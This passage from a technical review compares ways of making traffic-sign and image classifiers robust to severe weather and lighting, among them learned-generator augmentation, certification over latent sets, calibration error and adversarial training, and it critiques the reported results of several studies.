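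They suggest that the noise was too strong. They estimate that the random settings lie about 23 from the centre, near the edge of the learned set, which has a radius of 28. The distance may be even greater, because their decoder takes 500 latent entries, and noise of this size across that many entries would put the average setting about 71 from the centre, far outside the set. In their lighting experiment, where the network labels the material at each pixel, they certified 12.4% of pixels at the radius that covers half of the lighting changes.

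The guarantee has a 0.1% chance of being wrong for each image, and it applies to the vote, not to the original classifier. To take the same vote for a snowy photograph, the program would need the clear version and the setting that made it snowy, but a car's camera supplies neither. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) applies the same theorem in another generator's latent space, and its guarantee also holds only within the certified radius.

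### Formal verification of generator and classifier

Wu and colleagues avoid the vote by verifying the generator and the original classifier as one network. With the clean image fixed, this network takes the latent setting $z$ as input and outputs a label. The verifier must prove that every $z$ with $\lVert z \rVert \le \delta$ leads to the correct label.

The difficulty is that image generators usually end in S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid, which keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, while many verifiers handle only piecewise-linear functions. Wu and colleagues approximate the sigmoids and improve the approximation only where the proof needs it:

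1. Enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines, which gives a looser network that allows every output of the real one and some others.
2. Ask the verifier whether any permitted setting causes an error in the looser network. If none does, the real network is safe as well.
3. If the verifier finds an error, check it in the real network. A genuine error ends the search.
4. If the looser network alone makes the error, add bounds made of two line segments to exclude it, and return to step 2.

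This refinement raised the average certified radius from 0.139 to 0.157 for one pair of networks on sheared (slanted) handwritten digits, and from 0.273 to 0.287 for one pair on foggy CIFAR-10 images. The next table shows how many images Wu and colleagues certified, out of 100 that a classifier with standard training labelled correctly.

| Variation | $\delta = 0.1$ | $\delta = 0.2$ | $\delta = 0.5$ |
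|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, digits | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Shear, digits | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Fog, CIFAR-10 | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The verifier was limited to 20 minutes per image, so an uncertified image may still be safe. Even so, classifiers with similar average accuracy can have very different certified shares. Wu and colleagues trained one classifier with pixel-wise adversarial training and another with invariant risk minimization, which looks for features that predict the label equally well in different training environments. On generated sheared digits, their accuracies were 79.5% and 78.7%. At $\delta = 0.1$, their certified shares were 73.8% and 37.0%. A classifier trained with random draws from a learned variation model (MDA) had the highest certified share, 86.6%, but it had been trained for the type of change in the test.

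These radii are small. The shear problem later became a benchmark in an annual verification competition, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists it with 792 inputs. A digit has 784 pixels, so the other eight inputs are for the latent setting. A random draw of eight standard normal values typically lies about 2.8 from the centre, so a radius of 0.1 covers only changes very close to the generator's average shear.

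Researchers have since applied verifiers to larger generators. The 2025 competition included image generators joined to a second network that estimates the distance to a vehicle, with up to 68 million parameters in total, compared with fewer than a million in the shear networks. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses latent sets to verify driving controllers under changes in brightness and motion blur.

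*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still includes the shear benchmark and describes six classifiers trained to be easy to certify against pixel-wise changes. The leading verifier failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 cases within 1,000 seconds each. Eight of the 13 verifiers in the competition returned at least one incorrect result or omitted a required counterexample.

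### Where a certificate stops

A certificate over a learned set covers the images that the generator produces from settings within a given radius. If that radius is 5 and a blizzard corresponds to a setting at distance 8, the classifier could mislabel the blizzard image without contradicting the certificate.

The radius measures robustness only as well as the generator represents real changes. A larger radius does not help if the generator cannot produce the blizzard at any setting. A generator could even ignore its setting and always return the clear photograph. Every correct prediction would then have a certificate of unlimited radius, although the classifier might still fail in light snow. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the radius depends on the generator and propose that people inspect both the generated changes and the counterexamples.

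Real images can lie outside the set even when the generator is good. For CIFAR-10 corruptions, the closest generated images that Wong and Kolter found still differed from the real ones by about 0.07, or 18/255, per pixel value. An additional pixel-wise certificate around each generated image could cover the difference, but its radius would have to be larger than 8/255. Even at 8/255, the best CIFAR-10 classifier that Ladner and colleagues list has a certified accuracy of only 35.5%.

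### Calibration

A classifier also gives a confidence for each label, usually the probability it assigns to that label. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence differs from accuracy. To compute it, sort the $n$ test predictions into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ with similar confidence, and take the weighted average of the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, \big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

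Here $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of correct predictions in the group and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. Take 100 snowy images in two groups:

| Group | Images | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 60 | 95% | 45 (75%) | 20 points |
| Lower confidence | 40 | 60% | 22 (55%) | 5 points |

The ECE is $0.6 \times 20 + 0.4 \times 5 = 14$ percentage points.

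Confidence matters beyond the training range because a car can slow down or rely on another sensor when its sign classifier reports low confidence. This safeguard works only if confidence falls with accuracy. If P's average confidence stayed at 97% in level 5 snow, where its accuracy is 46%, its ECE would be at least 51 points, and a rule based on low confidence would miss many of the errors. A developer can correct confidence within the training range with labelled images, but has none from the reserved levels.

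A low ECE does not make a classifier useful. With 14 equally common signs, a classifier that always answers "stop" with a confidence of 1/14 has an ECE of zero. Overconfident and underconfident predictions can also cancel out within a group, so ECE depends on how predictions are grouped. ECE should therefore appear alongside accuracy at each level, with the same grouping for every method.

### Random seeds and significance tests

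Training the same classifier twice with different random seeds gives different results, so a comparison needs several runs of each method. Welch's t-test checks whether the difference between two averages is large compared with the variation between runs:

$$t = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the averages, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of runs. Suppose two methods average 70% and 68% over five runs each, both with a standard deviation of two points. Then $t$ is about 1.6, and a difference at least this large would occur about 15% of the time if the methods were equally good. Five runs each are too few to establish a two-point lead with this much variation.

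Martínez-Martínez and colleagues used this test to compare random draws (MDA) with gradient search (MAT) at the highest severity of snow and rain. In snow, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from 1.3 points in favour of MAT to 1.9 points in favour of MDA. The difference is not significant, but either method could still be more than a point better. In rain, the interval runs from 1.0 to 7.2 points in favour of MAT (p = 0.016).

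The rain result is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues ran four tests, two for accuracy and two for calibration. With four independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by four, to 0.0125, and the rain result's p-value is above that. They also compared the best version of each method at the highest severity, and choosing versions by their test results makes a p-value less reliable.

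Certified accuracy can vary far more between seeds than ordinary accuracy. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on handwritten digits, changing only the seed. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, while the share of images certified against small pixel-wise changes averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Picking the best seed is not a dependable solution. When Le and Cao split their test images in half, the networks that did best on one half also did best on the other for digits, but the two halves agreed only weakly for photographs of frost on Mars.

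Le and Cao did not study learned sets, but the variation may be similar there. Wu and colleagues give one certified figure per training method and do not report the spread between seeds, so MDA's lead over adversarial training could be partly due to luck.

### Rank summaries

Some comparisons replace scores with ranks. Mean reciprocal rank gives a method 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, then averages these values over the test conditions. Over all six levels, the mean reciprocal rank is 0.83 for P and 0.67 for Q. Over the reserved levels, it is 0.67 for P and 0.83 for Q. Because ranks ignore the size of a lead, P's three-point lead at level 3 counts as much as Q's 19-point lead at level 5.

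The measure also favours erratic methods. Among five classifiers, one that ranks first once and last twice scores 0.47, while one that ranks second twice and third once scores 0.44. Adding another classifier to the comparison can change every existing score, even though the classifiers' accuracies stay the same.

Ranking also puts classifiers in order when their accuracies differ only by chance. Dünkel and colleagues reduce this problem by treating two classifiers as tied when the intervals of one standard error either side of their accuracies overlap. The ranks still do not show how large the remaining differences are, so a reader also needs the accuracy at each reserved level and how much it varies between seeds.

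## Results for learned variation models at unseen severities

Robey and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a generator trained only on mild variation can prepare a classifier for severe variation. They tested snow, haze, rain and decolorization (a loss of colour) separately in CURE-TSR. The generator was trained on unlabelled images at levels 0 and 2. The MRT classifier, which used ten random draws, had labels only at level 0, whereas both baselines, standard training and adversarial training with a pixel-wise limit of 8/255, had labels at both levels. The table gives test accuracy in per cent at the held-out levels 3 to 5.

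| Variation | Level | Standard | Adversarial | MRT | MRT's lead over the better baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 3 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 88.0 | 1.5 |
| Snow | 4 | 74.8 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 0.5 |
| Snow | 5 | 60.9 | 61.8 | 70.7 | 8.9 |
| Haze | 3 | 55.2 | 83.8 | 83.9 | 0.1 |
| Haze | 4 | 54.0 | 63.1 | 79.1 | 16.0 |
| Haze | 5 | 47.5 | 53.4 | 70.1 | 16.7 |
| Decolorization | 3 | 87.9 | 84.7 | 90.5 | 2.6 |
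| Decolorization | 4 | 85.1 | 75.2 | 89.6 | 4.5 |
| Decolorization | 5 | 78.8 | 64.9 | 89.4 | 10.6 |
| Rain | 3 | 72.7 | 68.9 | 80.7 | 8.0 |
| Rain | 4 | 71.7 | 66.4 | 78.7 | 7.0 |
| Rain | 5 | 66.9 | 60.5 | 74.8 | 7.9 |

MRT outperforms both baselines in all 12 rows, although its classifier had fewer labelled images. Its mean lead over the better baseline is about 3 points at level 3, 7 at level 4 and 11 at level 5. At level 5, it makes half as many errors as the better baseline on decolorization and about a quarter fewer on snow and rain.

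Robey and colleagues conclude that their method's lead grows as severity rises. The average lead does grow, but haze accounts for much of the growth. Without haze, the mean lead is 4.0 points at both level 3 and level 4, and 9.1 points at level 5. The lead does not grow in rain.

The haze results also show that a small drop in accuracy can be misleading. From level 3 to level 5, standard training loses 7.7 points, MRT 13.8 and adversarial training 30.4. Standard training has the smallest drop because its accuracy is already only 55.2% at level 3. That is oddly low, since the classifier had trained on labelled haze only one level milder and adversarial training on the same images reached 83.8%.

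### Gaps in the 2020 experiment

Robey and colleagues give one figure per cell, without the number of runs or a measure of spread. The spread can be roughly estimated from the later study of snow and rain by Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, whose confidence intervals at level 5 imply that accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of about one point in snow and two in rain. If the classifiers in the 2020 study by Robey and colleagues varied by similar amounts, chance is unlikely to explain leads of 8 to 17 points. The leads of 0.1 points in level 3 haze and 0.5 points in level 4 snow are small enough to be due to chance.

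The results start at level 3, so they do not show whether the method lowers accuracy in clear weather, or how far accuracy falls from the edge of the training range. They also leave out MDA and MAT, so they do not show how much of MRT's gain comes from searching for hard images. As printed in the paper's pseudocode, MRT picks the hardest of ten whole batches, which is close to drawing settings at random. The gain may therefore come mostly from the generated images themselves.

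AugMix is also missing, but Robey and colleagues compared it with MDA on ImageNet-C, using corruptions the generator had already learned from other object categories. The figures are again accuracy in per cent.

| Corruption | Standard | AugMix | MDA, 3 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 20.9 | 1.1 | 31.1 |
| Contrast | 41.1 | 0.7 | 50.0 |
| Brightness | 26.9 | 0.6 | 53.0 |
| Fog | 8.7 | 29.1 | 24.6 |
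| Frost | 16.3 | 29.5 | 36.0 |

Random guessing among the fifty categories would score 2%, so AugMix's first three scores are below chance. That suggests a fault in the training or evaluation rather than a weakness in AugMix. In fog, where AugMix clearly worked, it beat MDA by 4.5 points.

### A second severity test in Robey's thesis

Robey's thesis contains another version of the CURE-TSR experiment, which partly changes the conclusion. The generator learned from levels 0 and 1, and every classifier trained on the same labelled images from those levels. The baselines therefore have no advantage in labels, and the comparison with standard training isolates the generator's benefit over training on the mild images alone. Robey tested at levels 2 to 5, over five trials, and included shadow as a fifth kind of variation. The next table gives accuracy at level 5, with each method followed by its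 number of draws or gradient steps.

| Variation | Standard | Adversarial | MRT-1 | MRT-10 | MDA-5 | MAT-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 52.8 | 56.1 | 68.4 | 68.4 | 68.5 | 58.3 |
| Decolorization | 69.5 | 74.3 | 80.3 | 80.6 | 81.0 | 69.7 |
| Shadow | 76.4 | 73.6 | 81.0 | 79.5 | 80.6 | 76.0 |
| Haze | 51.2 | 51.1 | 58.8 | 60.4 | 62.5 | 47.0 |
| Rain | 80.4 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 81.6 | 79.8 | 63.3 |

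Random draws from the generator helped a lot in snow, haze and decolorization, and by a few points in shadow. Averaged over the five kinds, MRT-1 reached 74.0%, MRT-10 74.1% and MDA-5 74.5%, so choosing the hardest of ten draws was barely better than using a single random draw.

The lead of MRT-10 over the better baseline, in percentage points, again tends to grow with severity:

| Variation | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
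|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 12.3 |
| Decolorization | −3.4 | −2.4 | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| Shadow | −1.6 | −0.8 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Haze | −0.2 | 3.7 | 14.1 | 9.2 |
| Rain | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Mean | −0.7 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 6.2 |

One level above the training range, MRT-10 is behind in three of the five cases. A developer who expects conditions only slightly worse than those in training would gain little from the generator and would lose more than three points in decolorization.

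In rain, MRT's 2020 lead of about eight points over standard training does not appear in the thesis. Robey attributes this to rain changing the images less than the other conditions do, and standard training does still reach 80.4% at level 5. But in the 2020 table, standard training reached only 66.9% in level 5 rain, despite training on labelled images with heavier rain, and even MRT's 74.8% was below the thesis's result for standard training. Heavier rain in the training images should make level 5 easier, so something else must differ between the two experiments. The haze baseline shows the same discrepancy, scoring 78.8% at level 3 after training on level 1 haze but 55.2% after training on level 2.

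For snow and decolorization, standard training scored 8.1 and 9.3 points higher at level 5 in the 2020 paper, as expected given its more severe training images there. The leads for these two kinds of variation are the most trustworthy in the 2020 table. The 2020 lead in rain may come from a weak baseline.

In the thesis, Robey describes the accuracies in a related table as averages of each run's peak. If the severity results follow the same practice, each score is based on the run's best results on the test images, so all the scores are a little too high. Adversarial training in the thesis allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value, almost ten times the limit in the 2020 paper, so the two adversarial baselines are not comparable.

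It is also unclear what the generator did with the level 1 training images. The pseudocode applies the generator to every image in a batch. If the code did the same here, it added snow to signs that were already snowy, and some of the resulting images may have looked like level 2 or higher. That could help explain why such mild training data was enough for a 12-point lead in level 5 snow.

### Snow and rain over five runs

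Martínez-Martínez and colleagues trained on 19,610 clean CURE-TSR images and tested on 3,334 images per level, averaging five runs of each method. They used the same kind of generator as Robey and colleagues and the same small classifier, which has two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They trained the generator-based methods at "severity 2" and at "severity 5".

Testing at level 5 after training at severity 5 is an in-range test. Training at severity 2 and testing at levels 3 to 5 appears to be a beyond-range test, but that depends on what "severity" means. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues define it as a hyperparameter that limits the nuisance space, and they do not state which CURE-TSR levels the generator learned from. There are two possibilities:

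- They trained separate generators on level 2 and level 5 images. The severity 2 results are then a true beyond-range test.
- They trained one generator on images up to level 5 and restricted its settings. Level 5 is then in the training range of both versions, and the comparison only shows the effect of using milder settings.

The labels 2 and 5 match the dataset's levels, which suggests separate generators, but the formal definition suggests restricted settings. The results below are evidence about severities beyond the training range only if the generators were separate.

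On level 5 snow, training at severity 5 gave accuracies of 76.1% for MDA, 76.2% for MRT and 75.8% for MAT. Training at severity 2 instead lowered accuracy by two to three points for MRT and the hybrid MDAT. MRT still reached about 73% or 74%, compared with about 55% for AugMix and at most about 65% for the other baselines. If this is a beyond-range result, it agrees well with the two earlier snow experiments.

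Rain produced a stranger pattern. The table gives accuracy at level 5.

| Method | Training images other than clean ones | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 57.9 |
| Adversarial | Pixel-wise changes up to 8/255 | 54.0 |
| AugMix | Hand-written transformations | 29.7 |
| MDA | Generated, severity 5 | 59.2 |
| MRT | Generated, severity 5 | 59.5 |
| MRAT | Generated, severity 5 | 60.1 |
| MAT | Generated, severity 5 | 62.8 |
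| MDA | Generated, severity 2 | 66.1 |
| MAT | Generated, severity 2 | 70.2 |

Training at severity 2 instead of severity 5 raised accuracy in the heaviest rain by about seven points for both MDA and MAT. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues call only the MAT result surprising, but MDA trained at severity 2 also beat every method trained at severity 5.

At severity 5, MDA and MRT scored less than two points higher than a classifier trained without rain. Training on a good imitation of the test conditions should help more than that, so the generator is the most likely cause. If its heavy rain looks wrong or hides the sign, the classifier learns little from it. Its lighter rain may be more realistic. Inspecting the generated images would be an easy way to check.

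None of the baselines trained on real images of mild snow or rain, so the leads over them reflect the value of both the mild images and the generator. The thesis experiment separates the two effects. AugMix was at a further disadvantage, scoring 29.7% without its consistency loss, which rewards the classifier for giving similar predictions on differently altered copies of an image. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues left out this loss and used the same sum of clean and altered losses for every method, which made the comparison uniform.

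Accuracies from different CURE-TSR experiments cannot be combined into one ranking. In level 2 snow, for example, adversarial training scored 96.6% here and 88.4% in Robey's thesis, even though only the thesis classifier had trained on snow.

### Calibration in severe weather

Of these groups, only Martínez-Martínez and colleagues report calibration on weather. In level 5 snow, the expected calibration error (ECE) was about 20% for MDA, MRT and MAT trained at severity 5, and 30% to 32% for the baselines. ECE differed by about as much as accuracy did, so much of the improvement could reflect fewer errors. A classifier with 76% accuracy and 20% ECE would have an average confidence of about 96% if it were overconfident at every confidence level.

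Calibration improved more than accuracy in rain. MAT trained at severity 5 was 4.9 points more accurate than standard training, and its ECE was 20.6%, compared with more than 30% for standard training. The hybrid MRAT had a slightly lower ECE of 20.0%, while AugMix had an ECE of 54.6%. Assuming again that the models were overconfident, AugMix and MAT were about equally confident in heavy rain, at 84% and 83%, although AugMix was right less than half as often.

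Milder training gave slightly better calibration in mild conditions. In level 2 snow, MAT had an ECE of 3.6% after training at severity 2 and 4.1% after training at severity 5. At level 5, the best version of MAT had an ECE 0.3 points lower than the best version of MDA in snow and 1.6 points lower in rain, but neither difference was significant.

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues also rank the methods by mean reciprocal rank, combining accuracy and ECE over both kinds of weather and all severity levels, including clean images. MAT trained at severity 5 ranks first (0.506), followed by MRAT (0.475) and MAT trained at severity 2 (0.435). This ranking is a poor guide to performance in severe weather, since mild and clean images make up much of it and the top method was trained at the highest severity.

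### Brightness in photographs of house numbers

In *Towards Robustness to Natural Variations and Distribution Shift*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and Caceres (2024) trained classifiers on dark SVHN photographs and tested them at low, medium and high brightness. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs. "Brightness augmentation" means randomly applying a single hand-written brightness transformation.

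| Method | High | Medium | Low | Calibration error at high brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.3 ± 4.3 | 67.4 ± 4.2 | 87.4 ± 0.9 | 47.8 ± 6.8 |
| Adversarial | 50.7 ± 7.5 | 75.6 ± 4.3 | 89.4 ± 0.4 | 36.2 ± 12.8 |
| Brightness augmentation | 77.7 ± 2.5 | 86.6 ± 1.0 | 87.3 ± 2.1 | 19.0 ± 1.5 |
| AugMix | 82.6 ± 1.8 | 86.9 ± 0.4 | 88.9 ± 0.6 | 7.8 ± 1.8 |
| MDA | 78.4 ± 2.1 | 84.8 ± 0.5 | 83.9 ± 3.6 | 7.7 ± 1.3 |
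| MRT | 79.8 ± 0.4 | 85.2 ± 1.0 | 86.3 ± 1.9 | 7.0 ± 0.9 |
| MAT | 80.3 ± 0.2 | 85.9 ± 0.2 | 87.7 ± 0.7 | 5.5 ± 0.7 |
| MDAT | 78.2 ± 1.2 | 84.3 ± 0.8 | 86.7 ± 1.1 | 8.1 ± 1.3 |
| MRAT | 76.9 ± 0.8 | 83.9 ± 0.6 | 87.8 ± 0.4 | 8.9 ± 1.4 |
| AugMix-RT | 82.7 ± 0.7 | 86.5 ± 0.5 | 88.9 ± 0.4 | 5.8 ± 1.4 |

AugMix beats MAT by 2.3 points at high brightness, but MAT does better in snow and rain. However, AugMix and the brightness augmentation used the same PyTorch function that made the test images, and a developer preparing for a blizzard has no function that reproduces the conditions the classifier will face.

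The generator had an advantage because Robey and colleagues had trained it to turn dark photographs into bright ones, using real SVHN photographs with an average pixel value above 180 out of 255. High brightness was therefore within its training range. Only the classifiers given standard or adversarial training were tested at brightness well beyond their training data.

Access to the right function does not fully explain AugMix's lead. The simple brightness augmentation had the same access but scored 77.7%, below MDA, MRT and MAT, with more than twice their calibration error. Mixing several transformations seems to have helped AugMix, even though only one of them matched the test. AugMix's lead over MAT is barely significant on its own (Welch's t-test, p just under 0.05), and it is one of many possible comparisons among ten methods.

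When a short formula describes the variation, as it does for brightness, a learned generator offers no clear gain in accuracy over hand-written transformations. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues reach much the same conclusion, and they found no clear winner in further experiments on contrast and with a quarter of the training data.

### Corruptions at a familiar severity

In contrast, Wong and Kolter did not test their classifiers at severities above the training range. They trained on corruptions at level 5, the highest, and their strongest test attack stayed well inside the latent radius used in training. They tested the 12 kinds of corruption from training and three new ones: Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. The last three columns give robust accuracy at three latent radii.

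| Training | Clean | 12 familiar kinds | 3 unseen kinds | Radius 2.7 | Radius 3.9 | Radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 20.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| On the corrupted images | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Generator, random draws | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Generator, gradient search | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 72.1 | 66.1 | 55.6 |
| AugMix | 92.0 | 68.8 | 82.9 | 39.5 | 34.4 | 16.8 |
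| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ ball | 90.8 | 74.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 | 48.1 | 20.6 |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ ball | 89.7 | 71.2 | 80.3 | 60.2 | 50.7 | 23.6 |

Direct training on the corrupted images is the most informative comparison, because it used the same source of variation without a generator. The generator raised accuracy by about three points on the familiar kinds of corruption and about five on the unseen kinds. Wong and Kolter tuned the learning rate for direct training and reused it for the other methods they trained themselves, so the tuning did not favour the generator. The gain may come from greater variety, since direct training had 12 fixed versions of each photograph, while the generator can produce new ones at every step, including blends of two corruptions.

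Wong and Kolter warn that the other baselines' lower scores are to be expected, since those baselines had no access to the corrupted images. They also could not reproduce AugMix's published CIFAR-10 results with its official code, a problem other users had reported. Four of the generator studies include AugMix. Two used a version that was incomplete or performed below its published level, and in a third AugMix scored below chance on three corruptions. Of these studies, only the one on SVHN brightness has no obvious fault in its AugMix baseline, and in that study AugMix outperformed the generator.

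Wong and Kolter's lighting experiment, in which a network labels the material at each pixel, had the opposite result on ordinary images. A radius of 17 covers the full learned set.

| Training | Ordinary lighting changes | Radius 7.35 | Radius 8.81 | Radius 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed lighting angle | 37.2 | 26.3 | 24.2 | 14.9 |
| Real photographs, varied lighting | 45.2 | 38.0 | 36.5 | 27.1 |
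| Generator, random draws | 41.5 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 24.7 |
| Generator, gradient search | 41.7 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 35.4 |

Training on real photographs taken in varied lighting beat both generator methods by more than three points on ordinary changes. The generator did better only when it was used with gradient search and tested against an attack on its own latent space. Generated images can therefore be a poor substitute for real ones when a developer has enough real ones. Developers facing unseen severities have no real images of the severe conditions, so this result is a reason to collect some where possible.

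### Random draws or gradient search

Robey and colleagues write that random draws generally gave better results than gradient search. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues recommend MAT for severe weather. The 2020 paper's results are more mixed than its summary suggests. In the next table, the generator learned from unlabelled images of the test condition, so the condition was in its training range. GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs. ADDA, a domain adaptation method, uses the unlabelled images to bring the network's internal representations of the two conditions closer together.

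| Change | Standard | Adversarial | ADDA | MDA | MRT | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, brighter | 30.5 | 36.2 | 60.1 | 69.5 | 70.9 | 52.2 |
| SVHN, more contrast | 55.9 | 57.9 | 54.6 | 74.1 | 74.3 | 55.2 |
| GTSRB, brighter | 40.3 | 34.7 | 27.6 | 48.3 | 50.4 | 64.8 |
| GTSRB, more contrast | 44.5 | 41.9 | 14.7 | 69.4 | 68.4 | 55.1 |
| CURE-TSR, snow | 52.0 | 53.0 | 16.1 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 72.3 |
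| CURE-TSR, haze | 57.2 | 50.9 | 49.2 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 74.6 |
| CURE-TSR, rain | 62.6 | 62.3 | 16.5 | 73.7 | 75.2 | 75.3 |

MAT has the highest score in three of the seven rows. For the three kinds of weather, the three methods score within five points of each other. The average favours random draws because MAT did very badly on both SVHN changes and on contrast in GTSRB.

The results conflict most sharply for level 5 rain. In Robey's thesis, MAT trails MDA by 16.5 points, but in the study by Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, it leads by 4.1 points after training at severity 2. Both studies used CURE-TSR, the same kind of generator and ten gradient steps.

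Robey attributes MAT's poor results to local search. MAT looks for hard settings near its starting point, while MRT and MDA draw from the whole nuisance space. If this were the main reason, the hybrids MDAT and MRAT should do better than MAT because they start from random settings, but they did no better in snow and rain and slightly worse on SVHN brightness. The explanation might still hold for the generators in the thesis, where nobody tested the hybrids.

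Spoiled images are a more plausible cause. In the thesis, MAT scored 75.8% in level 2 haze and 72.0% in level 2 rain, at least ten points below standard training. If the search had merely failed to find hard examples, MAT would have trained on fairly easy images and should have done about as well as the baselines. Such a large loss so close to the training range suggests that the search made the generator produce images that harmed training. Small differences in the step size or the limits on $\delta$ could determine whether this happens, which would explain why MAT works in one study and fails in another.

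Robey and colleagues suggest using random draws when images vary in several ways or degrees, and MAT when there is one challenging source of variation. The results in the thesis do not support this suggestion, because each generator there learned a single kind of variation at a single level, yet MAT was the weakest generator method at level 5 for all five kinds.

The amount of training also differs. In the thesis, MDA made five altered copies of each image and MAT made one, while in the later study of snow and rain both made one. The extra copies could explain some of MDA's advantage in the thesis, although MRT-1 had one copy per image and did almost as well.

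The classifier's purpose may also matter. Wong and Kolter's gradient search helped mainly against a deliberate attack. On the three unseen corruptions, it was only 0.3 points better than random draws, so there is little reason to expect it to do better in a blizzard. A direct test would train MDA and MAT with the same generator and number of altered copies, try several step sizes for MAT, and save the images its search selects.

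## Adversarial training under stronger variation

On CURE-TSR, classifiers trained with a learned generator mostly beat adversarially trained ones in severe weather. However, adversarial training has the practical advantage of needing no pictures of snow, not even mild snow. It searches for small, harmful pixel changes, and whether this also prepares a classifier for large natural changes depends on which changes the search covers.

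### What the search teaches

The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite its name, it climbs the loss as MAT's search does, but it changes pixels instead of generator settings. It starts from a random change $\delta$ within the bound $\epsilon$ and repeats the update

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta\, \ell(x+\delta,\, y;\, w))\big)$$

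Using the sign of the gradient moves every pixel value by a full step $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. Clipping then pulls back any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) uses ten steps of 2/255 and a bound of 8/255, so a pixel value of 100 on the 0–255 scale can end up anywhere from 92 to 108.

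Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained the same large network on CIFAR-10 with standard training and with adversarial training. Standard training gave 95.4% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% under attack at 8/255, while adversarial training gave 86.4% and 45.1%. Adversarial training made the network keep the correct label more often when many pixels shift slightly in a harmful combination, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by nine points.

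### Brightness and haze compared with the bound

Most people would barely notice if every pixel value in an image rose by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but that change is 25.5/255, more than three times the bound. A layer of pale grey haze of value $g$ and opacity $a$ changes a pixel value $x$ by $a(g-x)$. The table assumes $g = 0.8$.

| Change | Largest change to one pixel value |
|---|---|
| Usual training bound | 8/255 |
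| Uniform brightness shift of 0.1 | 25.5/255 |
| Haze at 10% opacity, over a black pixel | 20.4/255 |
| Haze at 50% opacity, over a black pixel | 102/255 |
| White snowflake over a black pixel | 255/255 |

Even the thinnest CURE-TSR haze, at 10% opacity, is outside the bound wherever the sign is dark.

The size of an image change is a poor guide to how hard the image becomes to classify, though. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found that a network with standard training averaged 94.0% accuracy over the five brightness levels of CIFAR-10-C. The bound on size excludes large changes that are nearly harmless, such as changes in brightness, even though it allows tiny ones that reduce accuracy to zero.

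Ford and colleagues also give a geometric argument that helps to explain which natural changes adversarial training should help with. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.1$ typically moves it a distance of $0.1\sqrt{3072} \approx 5.54$. A uniform brightness shift of 0.1 moves it equally far. For a linear classifier whose decision boundary is at distance $d$ from the image, the error rate in the noise is

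$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An error rate of 1% puts the boundary at a distance of only 0.23, because the noise spreads over thousands of directions and moves the image by only about 0.1 in any one of them. If adversarial training pushed the boundary out to 0.5, the error rate would fall below one in a million.

A brightness shift has its whole length of 5.54 in one direction, so it can cross a boundary 0.5 away if as little as 9% of that length points towards the boundary. Real networks are not linear, but Ford and colleagues found that they closely follow the formula for noise. Adversarial training should therefore help a lot against noise, but it offers no such protection against brightness shifts or haze.

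### Attacks stronger than those in training

In Hou and Liu's separately trained baselines, robustness falls quickly once the attack radius exceeds the training radius. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a smaller network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack is a set of four attacks that finds more errors than PGD alone.

| Training radius | Clean | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
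|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1/255 | 93.1 | 76.8 | 51.0 | 20.5 | 7.1 |
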